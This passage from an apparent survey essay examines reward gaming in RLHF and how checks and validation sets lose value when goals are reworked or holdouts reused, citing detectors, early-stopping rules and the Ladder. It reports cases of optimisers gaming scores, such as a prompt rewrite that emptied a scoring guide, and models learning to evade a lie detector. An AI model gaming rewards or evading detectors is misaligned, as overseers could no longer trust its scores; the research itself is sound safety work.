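Other researchers have looked for a rule that stops training at a safe point without a second opinion. In *Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning* (2024), Karwowski and colleagues describe an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible behaviours fill a many-sided solid. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and training moves the point as far as it can in the direction of the proxy. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary, the best behaviours for the proxy and for the true goal start to differ when optimisation pushes the point against a face of the solid on which the two rewards disagree.

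Suppose the designers don't know the direction of the true reward, but know it lies within an angle θ of the proxy's direction. A training step will improve the true reward as long as the angle between the step and the proxy direction is less than 90° − θ. At the start, the point can move roughly straight along the proxy direction, so the angle is small. Once the point meets a face, it has to slide along that face, and the angle grows. The early-stopping rule halts training when the angle reaches 90° − θ. If θ is 30°, the limit is 60°, so a step at 45° is safe, and training stops before a step at 70°.

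This is a guarantee, which none of the other methods here can offer, but it has two drawbacks. Training often stops while the true reward could still have improved, because the rule has to allow for the worst direction within θ. The designers must also supply θ, and reward gaming in practice looks like more than a small approximation error. OpenAI's boat, for example, stopped racing altogether. If θ is 90°, training cannot begin under the rule, and if the designers wrongly believe that it is 30°, the guarantee no longer holds.

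A defender of the rule could reply that a reward model trained on many thousands of comparisons does approximate people's choices.

That defence holds for errors caused by too little data, but not for cases where the people themselves chose badly. Gao's experiments can't test those cases because they define the gold model's choices as correct. OpenAI openly made the same simplification, noting that even human preferences can fail to measure what we really care about.

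### Outliers inside the reward model

Another approach is to look for answers that are unlike anything the language model wrote before optimisation. In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt proposed treating reward gaming as an anomaly detection problem. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for language models, which uses the reward model's internal representations.

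They train a reward model that compresses each answer into a short list, typically of 128 or 256 numbers, and computes the score from that list alone. Training rewards the model for keeping information that predicts people's preferences and penalises it for keeping anything else. The detector works in three steps.

1. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers run the language model's ordinary answers through the reward model and record the average and spread of the resulting lists.
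2. During training, they measure how far each new answer lies from that average, relative to the spread in each direction. A distance of 3 means little in a direction where ordinary answers vary by 3, and a great deal where they vary by 0.1.
3. They flag an answer if a distance that large would have a probability below, say, 1 percent among ordinary answers. The share of flagged answers is their measure of how bad the gaming has become.

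The test assumes that ordinary answers follow a bell curve in this space. If they do, it will wrongly flag about 1 percent of them, so the warning sign is a flag rate well above that. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, answers that GPT-4 had labelled as gamed lay far from the ordinary ones, while other answers from the trained models stayed close. This pattern did not appear in a standard reward model.

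Miao and colleagues then used the measure to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta. On two datasets, stopping this way gave better answers than either training to the end against a standard reward model or adding a KL penalty. This result is more persuasive than a simulation because it shows a practical benefit in a real training run.

However, GPT-4 both labelled the gamed answers, by looking for repetition, excessive caution and irrelevance, and judged which model's answers were better. A confident falsehood has none of those three faults, so if GPT-4 also rated it as better when comparing answers, neither the labels nor the win rates would show a problem. An answer can also be far from the ordinary ones because it is unusually good, which is the same complaint Byrnes made about clever plans.

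The researchers also used the distance as a penalty during training, and the share of flagged answers then stayed low. Because training pushed that share down directly, the improved win rates are better evidence that the penalty worked than the low share is.

### Six detectors and a new title

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, measured how often automatic detectors missed reward gaming and how often they raised false flags. They collected 15,247 episodes (complete runs of a task) from 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. Three experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes, and the researchers compared these labels with the output of six detectors. The detectors flagged 81.7 percent of the episodes that involved gaming (recall), and 78.4 percent of the episodes they flagged really involved gaming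 (precision).

The six detectors rely on very different information. One flags scores outside their normal range, another flags unusual sequences of actions by the agent, and another flags interference with the code that computes the reward. But two compare the proxy reward with the true objective, which the researchers defined for every environment with help from a panel of experts. Designers who can measure the true objective at every step have less need of a detector, since they could often reward it directly.

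Precision and recall also don't determine how often honest runs are wrongly flagged, because that depends on how common gaming was among the labelled episodes. If half of those episodes involved gaming, the published figures would imply that about 22 percent of the honest ones were flagged. If only a fifth did, the rate would be under 6 percent. Even a 6 percent rate is a problem where gaming is rare. Among 1,000 runs of which ten involve gaming, a detector with that rate and the published recall would catch about eight of the ten and wrongly flag nearly 60 honest runs.

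Shihab and colleagues revised the paper in January 2026 under the title *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. A stress test changes something about an output that shouldn't affect its quality, such as its formatting, and checks whether the score changes. A large change suggests that the score came from a weakness in the evaluator. An advantage of this method is that it needs only a list of things that shouldn't matter, not a measurement of the true goal. However, the revision gives the same precision and recall for reinforcement learning as the first version, which credited them to the six detectors. Until somebody repeats the experiment, it is safer not to treat the figures as a measurement of either method.

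### EvalStop and its simulator

The simplest rule has the best published results. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) consider a company that rents out computers for training language models and wants to avoid wasting them on runs that have gone bad. EvalStop tests each run at regular intervals on a separate evaluation, such as a benchmark not used in the reward. If an RLHF run's score falls twice in a row, the system stops the run and keeps its best saved version.

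Zhang and colleagues compared this with two cruder rules. One stops a run when its training loss levels off, and the other stops every RLHF run 65 percent of the way through. The table shows their results and those of Shihab and colleagues, but the tasks are too different to rank the results against each other.

| Method | Gaming missed | Flags that were false | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
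| Shihab and colleagues, six detectors | 18.3% | 21.6% | depends on how common gaming was |
| Zhang and colleagues, EvalStop | 0.7% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| EvalStop, noisiest evaluation tested | 30.4% | 18.9% | 14.0% |
| Stop when the loss levels off | 61.7% | 43.0% | 24.7% |
| Stop every RLHF run at 65% | 0% | 42.9% | 64.5% |

The poor results for the training loss make sense, because it levels off in good and bad runs alike. But Zhang and colleagues got all their figures from a simulator, without training a language model. In the simulator, 60 percent of RLHF runs are gaming runs, whose evaluation score peaks between 55 and 75 percent of the way through and then falls. The other 40 percent are healthy, and their score rises to the end, apart from noise. A rule that looks for falling scores is bound to do well here, because the simulator makes scores fall only in gaming runs, apart from noise.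 The researchers acknowledge that the rule still needs to be replayed on records of real training.

The false-alarm rate also seems to include other types of training job in its denominator, as well as healthy RLHF runs. A rule that stops every RLHF run should have a false-alarm rate of 100 percent among the healthy ones, but its rate is 64.5 percent, probably because it leaves the other jobs alone. If so, EvalStop's rate among healthy RLHF runs is 1.5/64.5, or about 2.3 percent, and about 22 percent with the noisiest evaluation.

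Real runs may be harder still, because many of them level off. Suppose a healthy run's true quality stays constant over its last four evaluations, and only noise changes its score. The four scores can come in 24 equally likely orders, seven of which contain two falls in a row. EvalStop would therefore stop the run 29 percent of the time, however small the noise. This needn't matter to the company renting out the computers, because stopping a run that has levelled off wastes nothing. But a safety team that took every stop as evidence of reward gaming would wrongly conclude that these healthy runs were gaming the reward.

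The rule is also slow. If the model is evaluated after every 15 percent of training, two falls take up to 30 percent of the run to appear. With evaluations only every 30 percent, the rule rarely triggers early enough to save anything. Testing every 5 percent catches the decline sooner, and in the simulator the savings outweighed the extra testing.

EvalStop's main strength is that its evaluation is separate from the reward, so it depends heavily on how independent the two are. Many developers now have a language model assign the reward by judging outputs against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) notes that models trained this way can exploit the judge's hidden biases, and that the resulting behaviour is often subtle and mixes several biases. If the same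 judge, or a closely related model, also scores the separate evaluation, the evaluation score will rise with the reward, and a rule that waits for two falls in a row will never stop the run.

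## Why does reworking the goal until it passes amount to training on the validation set?

Even if a check is fully independent of the goal at first, designers can destroy that independence by repeatedly reworking the goal by hand. In *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, Gillen writes that if a plan fails validation, the goal is unsafe and "needs to be reworked". But he also warns that it would be easy to keep reworking the goal until a plan passed, which he calls "effectively training on the validation set". Designers who follow his advice to rework the goal often enough will end up doing this.

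### Three drafts of the coffee goal

Suppose the coffee robot's designer again holds back the owner's wish for quiet to use as a validation check. The first draft of the goal asks only for hot coffee on the desk in five minutes, and the robot chooses the two motorcycle couriers. The plan fails the noise check. The designer sees that the engines caused the noise and adds a rule against motor vehicles. The robot then picks two cyclists, who would hammer on the front door, so the second plan fails too. The designer adds a rule against knocking. The robot's third plan is to leave the front door wide open for the cyclists, and it passes.

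The designer wrote both new rules because of what the noise check revealed. Together they have the same effect as adding the noise limit to the goal, even though neither mentions noise. The owner still has to pay two couriers, and the front door is now open to the street.

The process went like this:

1. A plan made for the goal fails the check.
2. The designer learns which requirement it failed, and usually why.
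3. The designer changes the goal to prevent that failure.
4. The optimiser makes a new plan, and the designer runs the same check again.
5. The designer repeats this until a plan passes.

The designer and the optimiser are now carrying out a single search, with the designer trying goals and the optimiser trying plans. The check's results guide the search and determine when it ends. A pass used to be good evidence because neither the goal nor the plan had been selected for quietness. The search now selects for it, so with enough attempts it will end in a pass whether or not the goal is sound.

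Training a neural network on its validation data has the same effect, but much faster. The coffee designer made two changes, while a training algorithm works out how to adjust every parameter and repeats this many thousands of times. Checking against the validation data a few times may do little harm, and statisticians have worked out limits on how many times a data set can be reused before its results become unreliable.

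The designer could have reworked the goal better by asking why the robot chose couriers. They were only slightly more likely than the kettle to get the coffee there in time, but the goal ignored expense, so this small gain justified any amount of spending. If the designer had told the robot to spend no more than a cup of coffee normally costs, it would have gone back to the kettle, which is quiet. Both fixes pass the noise check, although the rule against knocking removes only a symptom and the spending limit removes the cause.

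### How much a failure gives away

Millidge saw this problem in his own proposal for validator reward models. Each rejection leaks information about the validators, and more leaks if they suggest improvements or if the language model remembers earlier rejections. He thought that repeatedly resetting a system based on the same validators' verdicts amounted to training on those validators with a bad algorithm.

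A more detailed result leaks more information. Information theory measures the leak in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. In the earlier example, a flawed goal's plan meets each of ten held-back requirements with probability 0.8. A designer who learns only whether the plan passed all ten receives about half a bit, because a failure was likely anyway. A designer who learns the result for each requirement receives about 7.2 bits. An explanation, such as "engines in the drive", reveals even more.

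A designer also needs these details to repair the goal. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes this trade-off in a system that automatically improves prompts, the written instructions given to a language model. One model proposes a change to the prompt and another grades it. If the grader rejects the change, its objections go back to the first model, which gets up to three attempts, with all earlier objections kept in memory. Wahi included this memory deliberately, but he points out that it can also lead a retry loop to converge on satisfying the grader instead of doing the task well. The memory lasts for only one round because each new round starts with fresh models.

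A score alone can mislead a search. In one of Wahi's early prototypes, a language model rated code from 1 to 5, and a second model rewrote the rater's instructions to bring its ratings closer to those of human experts. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The rater then produced prose without ratings, and the surrounding software filled in each missing rating with a 3. Because the experts' average was closer to 3 than to the rater's usual 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the empty guide. Exploiting this weakness in the software required no understanding of it, because the system kept whichever instructions scored best.

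### Throwing the draft away

The designer could instead discard the failed draft and start again without using anything the check revealed. Matt MacDermott argued for this in a 2025 post, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*. He thought developers who detect a misaligned AI system, meaning one whose goals differ from theirs, could use the detector for validation, and that this was not just a milder form of training against it. He was responding to the view that such developers can only pause AI development or train against the detector.

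In his example, developers have a list of ideas for training an AI system, and an idea picked at random produces a sound system 10 percent of the time. They also have a test that 90 percent of sound systems pass and 90 percent of flawed systems fail. The test is easy to evade because every flawed system that fails it has parameters very close to those of a flawed system that passes.

Suppose the developers penalise the system during training for failing the test, and it ends up passing. MacDermott puts the chance that it is sound at about 10 percent, the same as if there had been no test, because training that would have produced a detectably flawed system now produces one whose flaws the test misses. He admits that this isn't strictly a mathematical result, since nobody can be sure how the penalty would change training.

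Now suppose the developers save the test until training is over. If the system fails, they throw it away and train another using a new random idea. When one finally passes,

P(sound | pass) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5.

This figure does follow from the assumptions. The developers are sampling at random from the systems that pass, and half of those are sound.

MacDermott illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give £1,000,000 to a French speaker. Both test people by asking them to translate "I want a million pounds" into French. Alice stands on a street corner and asks passers-by until someone gets it right, and that person does speak French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the phrase. The first person to read it looks up the translation with ChatGPT and collects the money, so Bob's winner is no more likely to speak French than anyone else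 on the street.

Alice can ask as many people as she likes because her pass mark is fixed. Gao and colleagues found that picking the best of more and more answers eventually made the answers worse, even though the language model writing them never changed. Picking the best of n raises the standard with every extra answer, and the highest scores may come mostly from errors. MacDermott's developers stop at the first pass, so their hundredth system has to meet the same pass mark as their first. If they kept going in search of the highest score, the winner's curse would return.

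Blind retry still needs a reasonable supply of sound systems and a reasonable test. MacDermott accepts that if only 1 percent of systems are sound, and sound ones are twice as likely to pass as flawed ones, a system that passes has only a 2 percent chance of being sound. He suggests that a few decent independent tests could be as good as one very good test. Passing seven such independent tests would raise the chance that a system is sound from 1 percent to about 56 percent. But if sound systems pass each test with probability 0.9 and flawed ones with probability 0.45, only about one system in 118 will pass all seven. Even in the original example, the developers need between five and six attempts on average, and if they can make only three, there is a 55 percent chance that none will pass.

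MacDermott assumes that each idea has an independent 10 percent chance of working. In the comments, David Matolcsi said he expected the chances to be correlated, because perhaps alignment is easy and many of the ideas work, or perhaps it is hard and almost none do. In the extreme case, there is a 10 percent chance that every idea works and a 90 percent chance that none does. A system that passes on the first attempt then still has a 50 percent chance of being sound. If one system failed before it, the chance is only 10 percent, and if two failed, it is about 1 percent, because each failure is evidence that none of the ideas work. The person who replied to Matolcsi agreed that testing matters only when some ideas work and others don't, but doubted that every idea would work even if alignment were easy.

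### Disguise and repair

In practice, developers do something between training on the validation set and retrying blindly. MacDermott acknowledges that people building an image classifier, for example, use the validation scores of earlier attempts to choose what to try next. He thinks they still try a lot of things at random, and that overfitting to the validation set is a much smaller problem than it would be if they trained on it.

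His numbers can be extended to cover this middle ground. Out of 1,000 drafts, 100 are sound and 900 are flawed. The test passes 90 of the sound ones and 90 of the flawed ones, and the other 820 fail. Suppose the designers alter a share q of the failed drafts just enough to pass, which leaves sound drafts sound and flawed drafts flawed, and replace the rest with new random drafts. Then

P(sound | pass) = (0.09 + 0.01q) / (0.18 + 0.82q).

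| Share of failures disguised (q) | Drafts that pass, per 1,000 | Sound drafts among them | Chance that a passing draft is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 90 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 262 | 91 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 590 | 95 | 16% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

Disguising just one failure in ten does a lot of damage. Most drafts fail, so a tenth of the failures is still large compared with the number of drafts that passed unaltered. Of the 82 drafts that the designers alter at q = 0.1, only one is sound.

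A better test offers only limited protection against this. If the test were right 99 percent of the time, a draft that passed under blind retry would have a 92 percent chance of being sound. If a tenth of the failed drafts were disguised, that chance would drop to 50 percent, the same as with the weaker test when nobody tampers with them.

So far, we have assumed that rework only disguises flaws. Suppose instead that the designers rework every failed draft, repairing half of the 810 flawed ones and only disguising the other half. They then have 90 sound drafts that passed at once, 10 sound ones that failed by mistake and 405 repaired ones, for a total of 505 out of 1,000. That is about 51 percent, slightly better than blind retry, and no drafts are discarded. If the designers repair a share r of the flawed drafts that failed, the chance that a draft is sound is 0.1 + 0.81r, so guided rework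 beats blind retry once r is above 49 percent.

The designers can't learn r from the check, because all 1,000 drafts pass in the end and would also pass if r were zero, when the chance of soundness would be 10 percent. A second check of the same accuracy, which the designers had never consulted, would help. A pass on it would raise the chance of soundness from 51 to 90 percent if they had repaired half of the flawed failures, and from 10 to 50 percent if they had only disguised the flaws.

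Rework therefore spoils a check when it removes the failure but leaves the cause in place, as the rule against knocking did by changing only what the check measures. Repairing the cause also improves things that the check doesn't measure. The spending limit, for example, made the coffee quiet, but it also saved the owner money and kept the front door shut. A designer who repairs the cause has a better goal, but passing the same check is weaker evidence of this than passing it on the first draft would have been.

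### When training on the check might pay

Another commenter on MacDermott's post objected that there is nothing special about the systems that training happens to produce without the check. The original training objective may already be correlated with it, and changing that correlation can help or harm. The argument is easier to follow in terms of odds:

odds(sound | pass) = [P(pass | sound) / P(pass | flawed)] × odds(sound).

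Blind retry keeps the ratio in brackets high, while training on the check tends to lower it to 1. But training on the check might also raise the odds that a system is sound before it is checked. In MacDermott's example, the ratio is 9 and the starting odds are 1 to 9, so a system that passes has even odds of being sound. Training on the check would give the same odds if it made half of all systems sound, even if passing the check were then no evidence of soundness.

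A longer reply to the post explained how this might happen. A weak system early in training may be unable to fake the test, so a penalty at that stage could push it towards actually having the right values. If those values stick, which the reply treats as one possibility among several, the system may stay sound after it becomes clever enough to fake the test. The reply also recommended running a good test on throwaway systems to find bad ideas and drop them. This is guided rework too, but it changes the idea and not just the failing system.

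*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes an experiment on this question. Researchers built a set of 65,000 examples that pair truthful responses with deceptive ones. They trained a lie detector on the internal workings of language models, then let its verdicts influence the labels used in further training. The models had an incentive to deceive and could have learned to fool the detector, but under some conditions they learned to be honest. Honesty was more likely when the detector was accurate, when the models explored less during training, and when a stronger KL penalty kept them close to an honest reference model.

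MacDermott's claim that training against a detector is "doomed" is therefore too strong as a general rule. His example assumes that an evasive system is always close by, and the last two conditions probably make such a system harder to reach. But those conditions require an honest model to stay close to, so developers who already have one are better off than those in his example, who start with a 90 percent chance of a flawed system.

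### How people rework goals in practice

Most rewards in reinforcement learning come from trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92 percent said they had designed their latest reward function this way. The researchers then observed 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, designing rewards by trial and error.

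The task was a small game in which an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the true goal is for it to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible not hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They had an hour and tried an average of 4.1 different reward functions.

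Even here, 53 percent submitted a reward function that led to the wrong behaviour for at least some positions of the food and water. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The agent collects points at every step, so its best strategy was to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the numbers look reasonable as a ranking of how pleasant the states are.

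Booth and colleagues also tested whether participants had overfitted their rewards. They trained new agents on every reward function each participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. They called the final choice overfitted if one of the participant's rejected versions did much better with at least one of these algorithms. This was true of 15 of the 22 participants (68 percent) who had tried several versions and submitted one that worked for at least the easy layouts. One of them had rejected a reward function that scored 138,092 with a standard algorithm in favour of one that scored 1,031.

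The definition is rather strict, since a reward function could be the best for two of the algorithms and still count as overfitted. The participants had also overfitted to their own algorithm and settings, not to a held-back requirement. The study therefore doesn't measure how quickly a check loses its value, but it suggests that a few guided attempts by trained people can be enough to overfit.

About half of the study's participants explained at least once what they thought was wrong before they changed the reward. One realised that the penalty for being both hungry and thirsty was too high, because the agent would incur it on the way back to the water. Another assigned what they called "some arbitrary small value". But 83 percent chose reward values by judging how good each state was, and only 30 percent mentioned how rewards add up over time. A designer who overlooks this could reason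 carefully about a failure, make a change that seemed to fix it, and still have the wrong goal.

Automated systems can do the same thing faster. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, September 2026) compares three ways of optimising a language model against a score: changing its weights, selecting among its outputs, and rewriting its prompt. Held-back data can leak into all three. Developers may use the data to choose which version of the weights to keep, or to tune the selection procedure. When they rewrite a prompt, test cases and expected answers can end up in it almost word for word. Even an overall score leaks information if it is used repeatedly to decide which version to keep or when to stop.

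In one of Wahi's examples, a language model graded the explanations that another model gave for its findings. A rewritten prompt raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by adopting the grader's preferred vocabulary, but the model's precision at identifying defects didn't change. The higher pass rate disguised this lack of improvement, which was detected only because precision was measured separately. The paper is a theoretical framework with no new language-model experiments, so it can't show how common such cases are.

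Wahi's prompt-improvement system alerts the operators when the pass rate rises on the cases used for optimisation but not on the held-out ones. It also hides the held-out cases from the models that write and grade the changes. But if the operators drop a prompt whenever this alert appears, the held-out results affect which prompts are kept, so those cases slowly become part of the optimisation.

Sometimes optimising against a test does fix the underlying problem. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported on AI agents that developed training methods to correct ten faults in language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents tried to improve several public safety benchmarks at once without making the models much less capable. Their strongest methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in audits with longer conversations, and on models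 up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that those methods fixed the faults, because methods that only gamed the original benchmarks would probably have failed these further tests. The evidence covers only the strongest methods, however, and the original benchmark scores alone could not have shown whether the faults were fixed or just hidden.

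## How quickly does a validation set lose its value when it is reused?

A validation set loses its value slowly if designers choose all their attempts before they see any results. It can lose its value much faster under adaptive reuse, where each result shapes the next attempt. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, gives the usual strict advice that the test set should ideally stay in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. Researchers have nevertheless reused a few famous test sets for years, with much less harm than is possible in theory.

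### A hundred attempts fixed in advance

Suppose a validation set contains n photographs drawn at random from some source, and a model labels each one. The model's observed accuracy is the share of these photographs it labels correctly, and its true accuracy is the share it would label correctly in the whole source. A short derivation gives a limit on the gap between the two.

1. Take one model that nobody chose by looking at the validation set. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent measurements, the probability that the two accuracies differ by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2ε²n).
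2. Now take k such models. The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. The probability that any of the k observed accuracies is off by more than ε is therefore at most 2k exp(−2ε²n).
3. Choose an acceptable risk δ, set 2k exp(−2ε²n) equal to δ, and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n)).

With δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95 percent chance that all k observed accuracies are within ε of the true ones. The table gives ε for two sizes of validation set.

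| Cases (n) | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.030 |

The number of cases matters much more than the number of attempts, which appears inside a logarithm, although halving the error takes four times as many cases. With 50 photographs and 100 models, a model that scores 80 percent may have a true accuracy of only 51 percent. The bound covers all k models at once, so it holds for the best-scoring one despite the winner's curse.

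### A majority vote of random guesses

The first step of the derivation fails once somebody uses the validation results to build the next model, because the new model is not independent of the photographs. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) attack the leaderboard of an imaginary contest to show how much damage this can do. The contest has n yes-or-no questions with random hidden answers, so nobody can truly do better than 50 percent. An entrant cheats as follows.

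1. Submit k lists of random answers and note their scores.
2. Keep the lists that score above half and discard the rest.
3. Answer each question with the majority vote of the remaining lists.

With n = 10,000 and k = 10,000, the entrant keeps about 5,000 lists, whose average score is 50.4 percent. On any one question, an average of 2,520 of these lists are right, with chance typically moving the count up or down by about 35. The count is therefore usually above 2,500, and the majority answer is right on about 71 percent of the questions. The gain comes only from chance matches with the answers to these particular questions, so the same voting method would score 50 percent on new ones.

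In general, the expected score of the vote is about Φ(√(k/(πn))), where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed variable is less than x standard deviations above its mean. When k is much smaller than n, this is close to ½ + 0.23√(k/n), so the apparent gain grows in proportion to √(k/n). The next table compares the vote with the best of k random lists when n = 10,000. The true accuracy is 50 percent in every case.

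| Random lists (k) | Error bound for fixed attempts | Best single list | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 points | 51.3% | 52.2% |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 51.6% | 57.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.5 points | 51.9% | 71.4% |

Only the final submission depends on earlier results, but in the last row this single use of feedback produces an error of more than 21 points.

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted for the leaderboard. They copied the scoring of Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning contests and rounds scores to five decimal places. The leaderboard greatly overstated the accuracy of the final vote, which did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. The attack works as long as scores are accurate to about 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels, so Kaggle's rounding doesn't stop it.

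### An analyst who checks everything

An analysis that looks careful and is done in good faith can produce a result similar to that of submitting thousands of random lists. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 attributes and a random label, and split them equally into a training set and a holdout set (another name for a validation set). None of the attributes was related to the label.

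Their simulated analyst measured how strongly each attribute correlated with the label in the training set, then checked the correlation on the holdout set. The analyst kept an attribute only if both correlations had the same sign and were larger than one standard deviation of chance variation. The analyst then chose the 500 attributes with the strongest training correlations, combined them into a classifier that gave each attribute one vote, and measured its accuracy on the same holdout set. The classifier scored over 63 percent on both the training and holdout sets, although its true accuracy was 50 percent.

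The whole effect is due to chance. About a third of the correlations exceed one standard deviation by chance, so about a tenth do so in both sets. Half of those agree in sign, which leaves roughly 500 of the 10,000 attributes. Each predicts slightly better than chance on the holdout records, and a vote among 500 such attributes is right just over 63 percent of the time.

The analyst consulted the holdout set 10,000 times to choose the attributes before using it to measure the final accuracy, though a reader of the analysis might count only that last use. Dwork and colleagues note that cross-validation wouldn't have helped, because the analyst would still have used the same data to choose the attributes and test the classifier.

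### Rationing what the set reveals

The safe remedy is to collect a new holdout set for each round of testing, but this is expensive. Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout instead. The analyst can study the training set freely but can consult the holdout set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each question, such as the accuracy of a classifier, the algorithm works like this:

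1. It calculates the answer on both sets.
2. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, which varies slightly at random, it returns the training answer. The analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout answer with a little random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Only questions that reveal overfitting therefore use up the holdout set. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group while revealing little about any one member. If no single record has much influence on the answers, the analyst can't fit a model to the individual records.

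In the 10,000-attribute experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting and reported accuracies that were off by no more than about 0.04. When the researchers weakly linked 20 of the attributes to the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier. The proven guarantee requires far more data than this experiment suggests. With the constants in their theorem, answering 100 questions to within 10 points at 95 percent confidence would take about 1.4 million holdout cases, even with the smallest budget. Using a fresh set of 415 cases for each question would give the same assurance with 41,500 cases in total. The theorem saves data only when there are thousands of questions, though Dwork and colleagues don't intend its constants for direct use.

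Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder algorithm for leaderboards. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by some margin, and it rounds the score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old score, so the entrant learns only that the submission wasn't a clear improvement.

The Ladder works because the entrant can learn little from it. If the margin is one percentage point, the published score can improve only about 100 times. The entrant's next submission can depend only on when those improvements happened and which scores the Ladder published. In principle, one could therefore list, before the contest began, every submission the entrant might make, and apply the bound for fixed attempts to the whole list. The list is enormous, but the bound depends on the logarithm of its length. The error grows no faster than (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). With 4,000 cases,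 going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises this limit by about 11 percent, whereas √(k/n) becomes ten times as large.

The Ladder showed only a small bias under the majority-vote attack. But it assumes that entrants can't avoid the limits by opening more accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

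An even stricter version reveals one bit per submission, which is whether it is a new best. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, calculate this version's guarantee for 5,000 validation cases, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements. The first score is accurate to within 2.4 percentage points and the seventh to within 4.7.

### What happened to the famous test sets

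If years of reuse had reduced a test set's value, models should do worse on new cases collected in the same way. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used intensively for almost ten years. They built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the original image sources and the original procedures for selecting and labelling images. They tested a decade's worth of models on the old and new sets.

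Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the drop equaled about five years of progress. Sampling error could explain only about one point. Either researchers had fitted their models to the old images (what Recht and colleagues call an adaptivity gap), or the new images were slightly harder despite the care taken (a distribution gap).

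To tell these apart, they compared earlier models with later ones. Later models were the product of more tuning on the same test set, so if tuning had caused the drop, they should have lost the most. In fact, they lost the least. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4 to 95.5 percent, while a much simpler one fell from 85.6 to 73.1. The accuracies fitted straight lines closely:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

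ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

Each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 set therefore came with about 1.7 points on the new one, and the models' ranking barely changed. Recht and colleagues also recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest of their new images. Their comparison would miss score inflation that was the same for every model, but it is strong evidence that years of progress were not mostly overfitting.

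Kaggle contests avoid the problem of harder new images because Kaggle splits one hidden test set in two. One part is used for the public leaderboard during the contest, and the other for the final, private ranking. Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two rankings in more than a hundred contests. Bertran and colleagues summarise the study as finding little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls the public leaderboards a "remarkably good indicator" of the private order, even in contests with thousands of teams.

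Blum and Hardt had seen the same thing on a smaller scale. They replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's ordinary scoring because there was hardly any overfitting to prevent.

*Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) reviews six more contests and finds no substantial overfitting to the entrants' own validation sets, despite repeated use. It suggests that the public leaderboard may have protected against overfitting, since a model that improved on an entrant's validation set but did worse on the leaderboard was probably overfitted. The leaderboard was in effect a second validation set that revealed only a summary score.

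### Why the harm was so small

Blum and Hardt suggest that many researchers follow the Ladder's rule without knowing it. If they use a test set only to check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best, they learn little about the individual cases in it.

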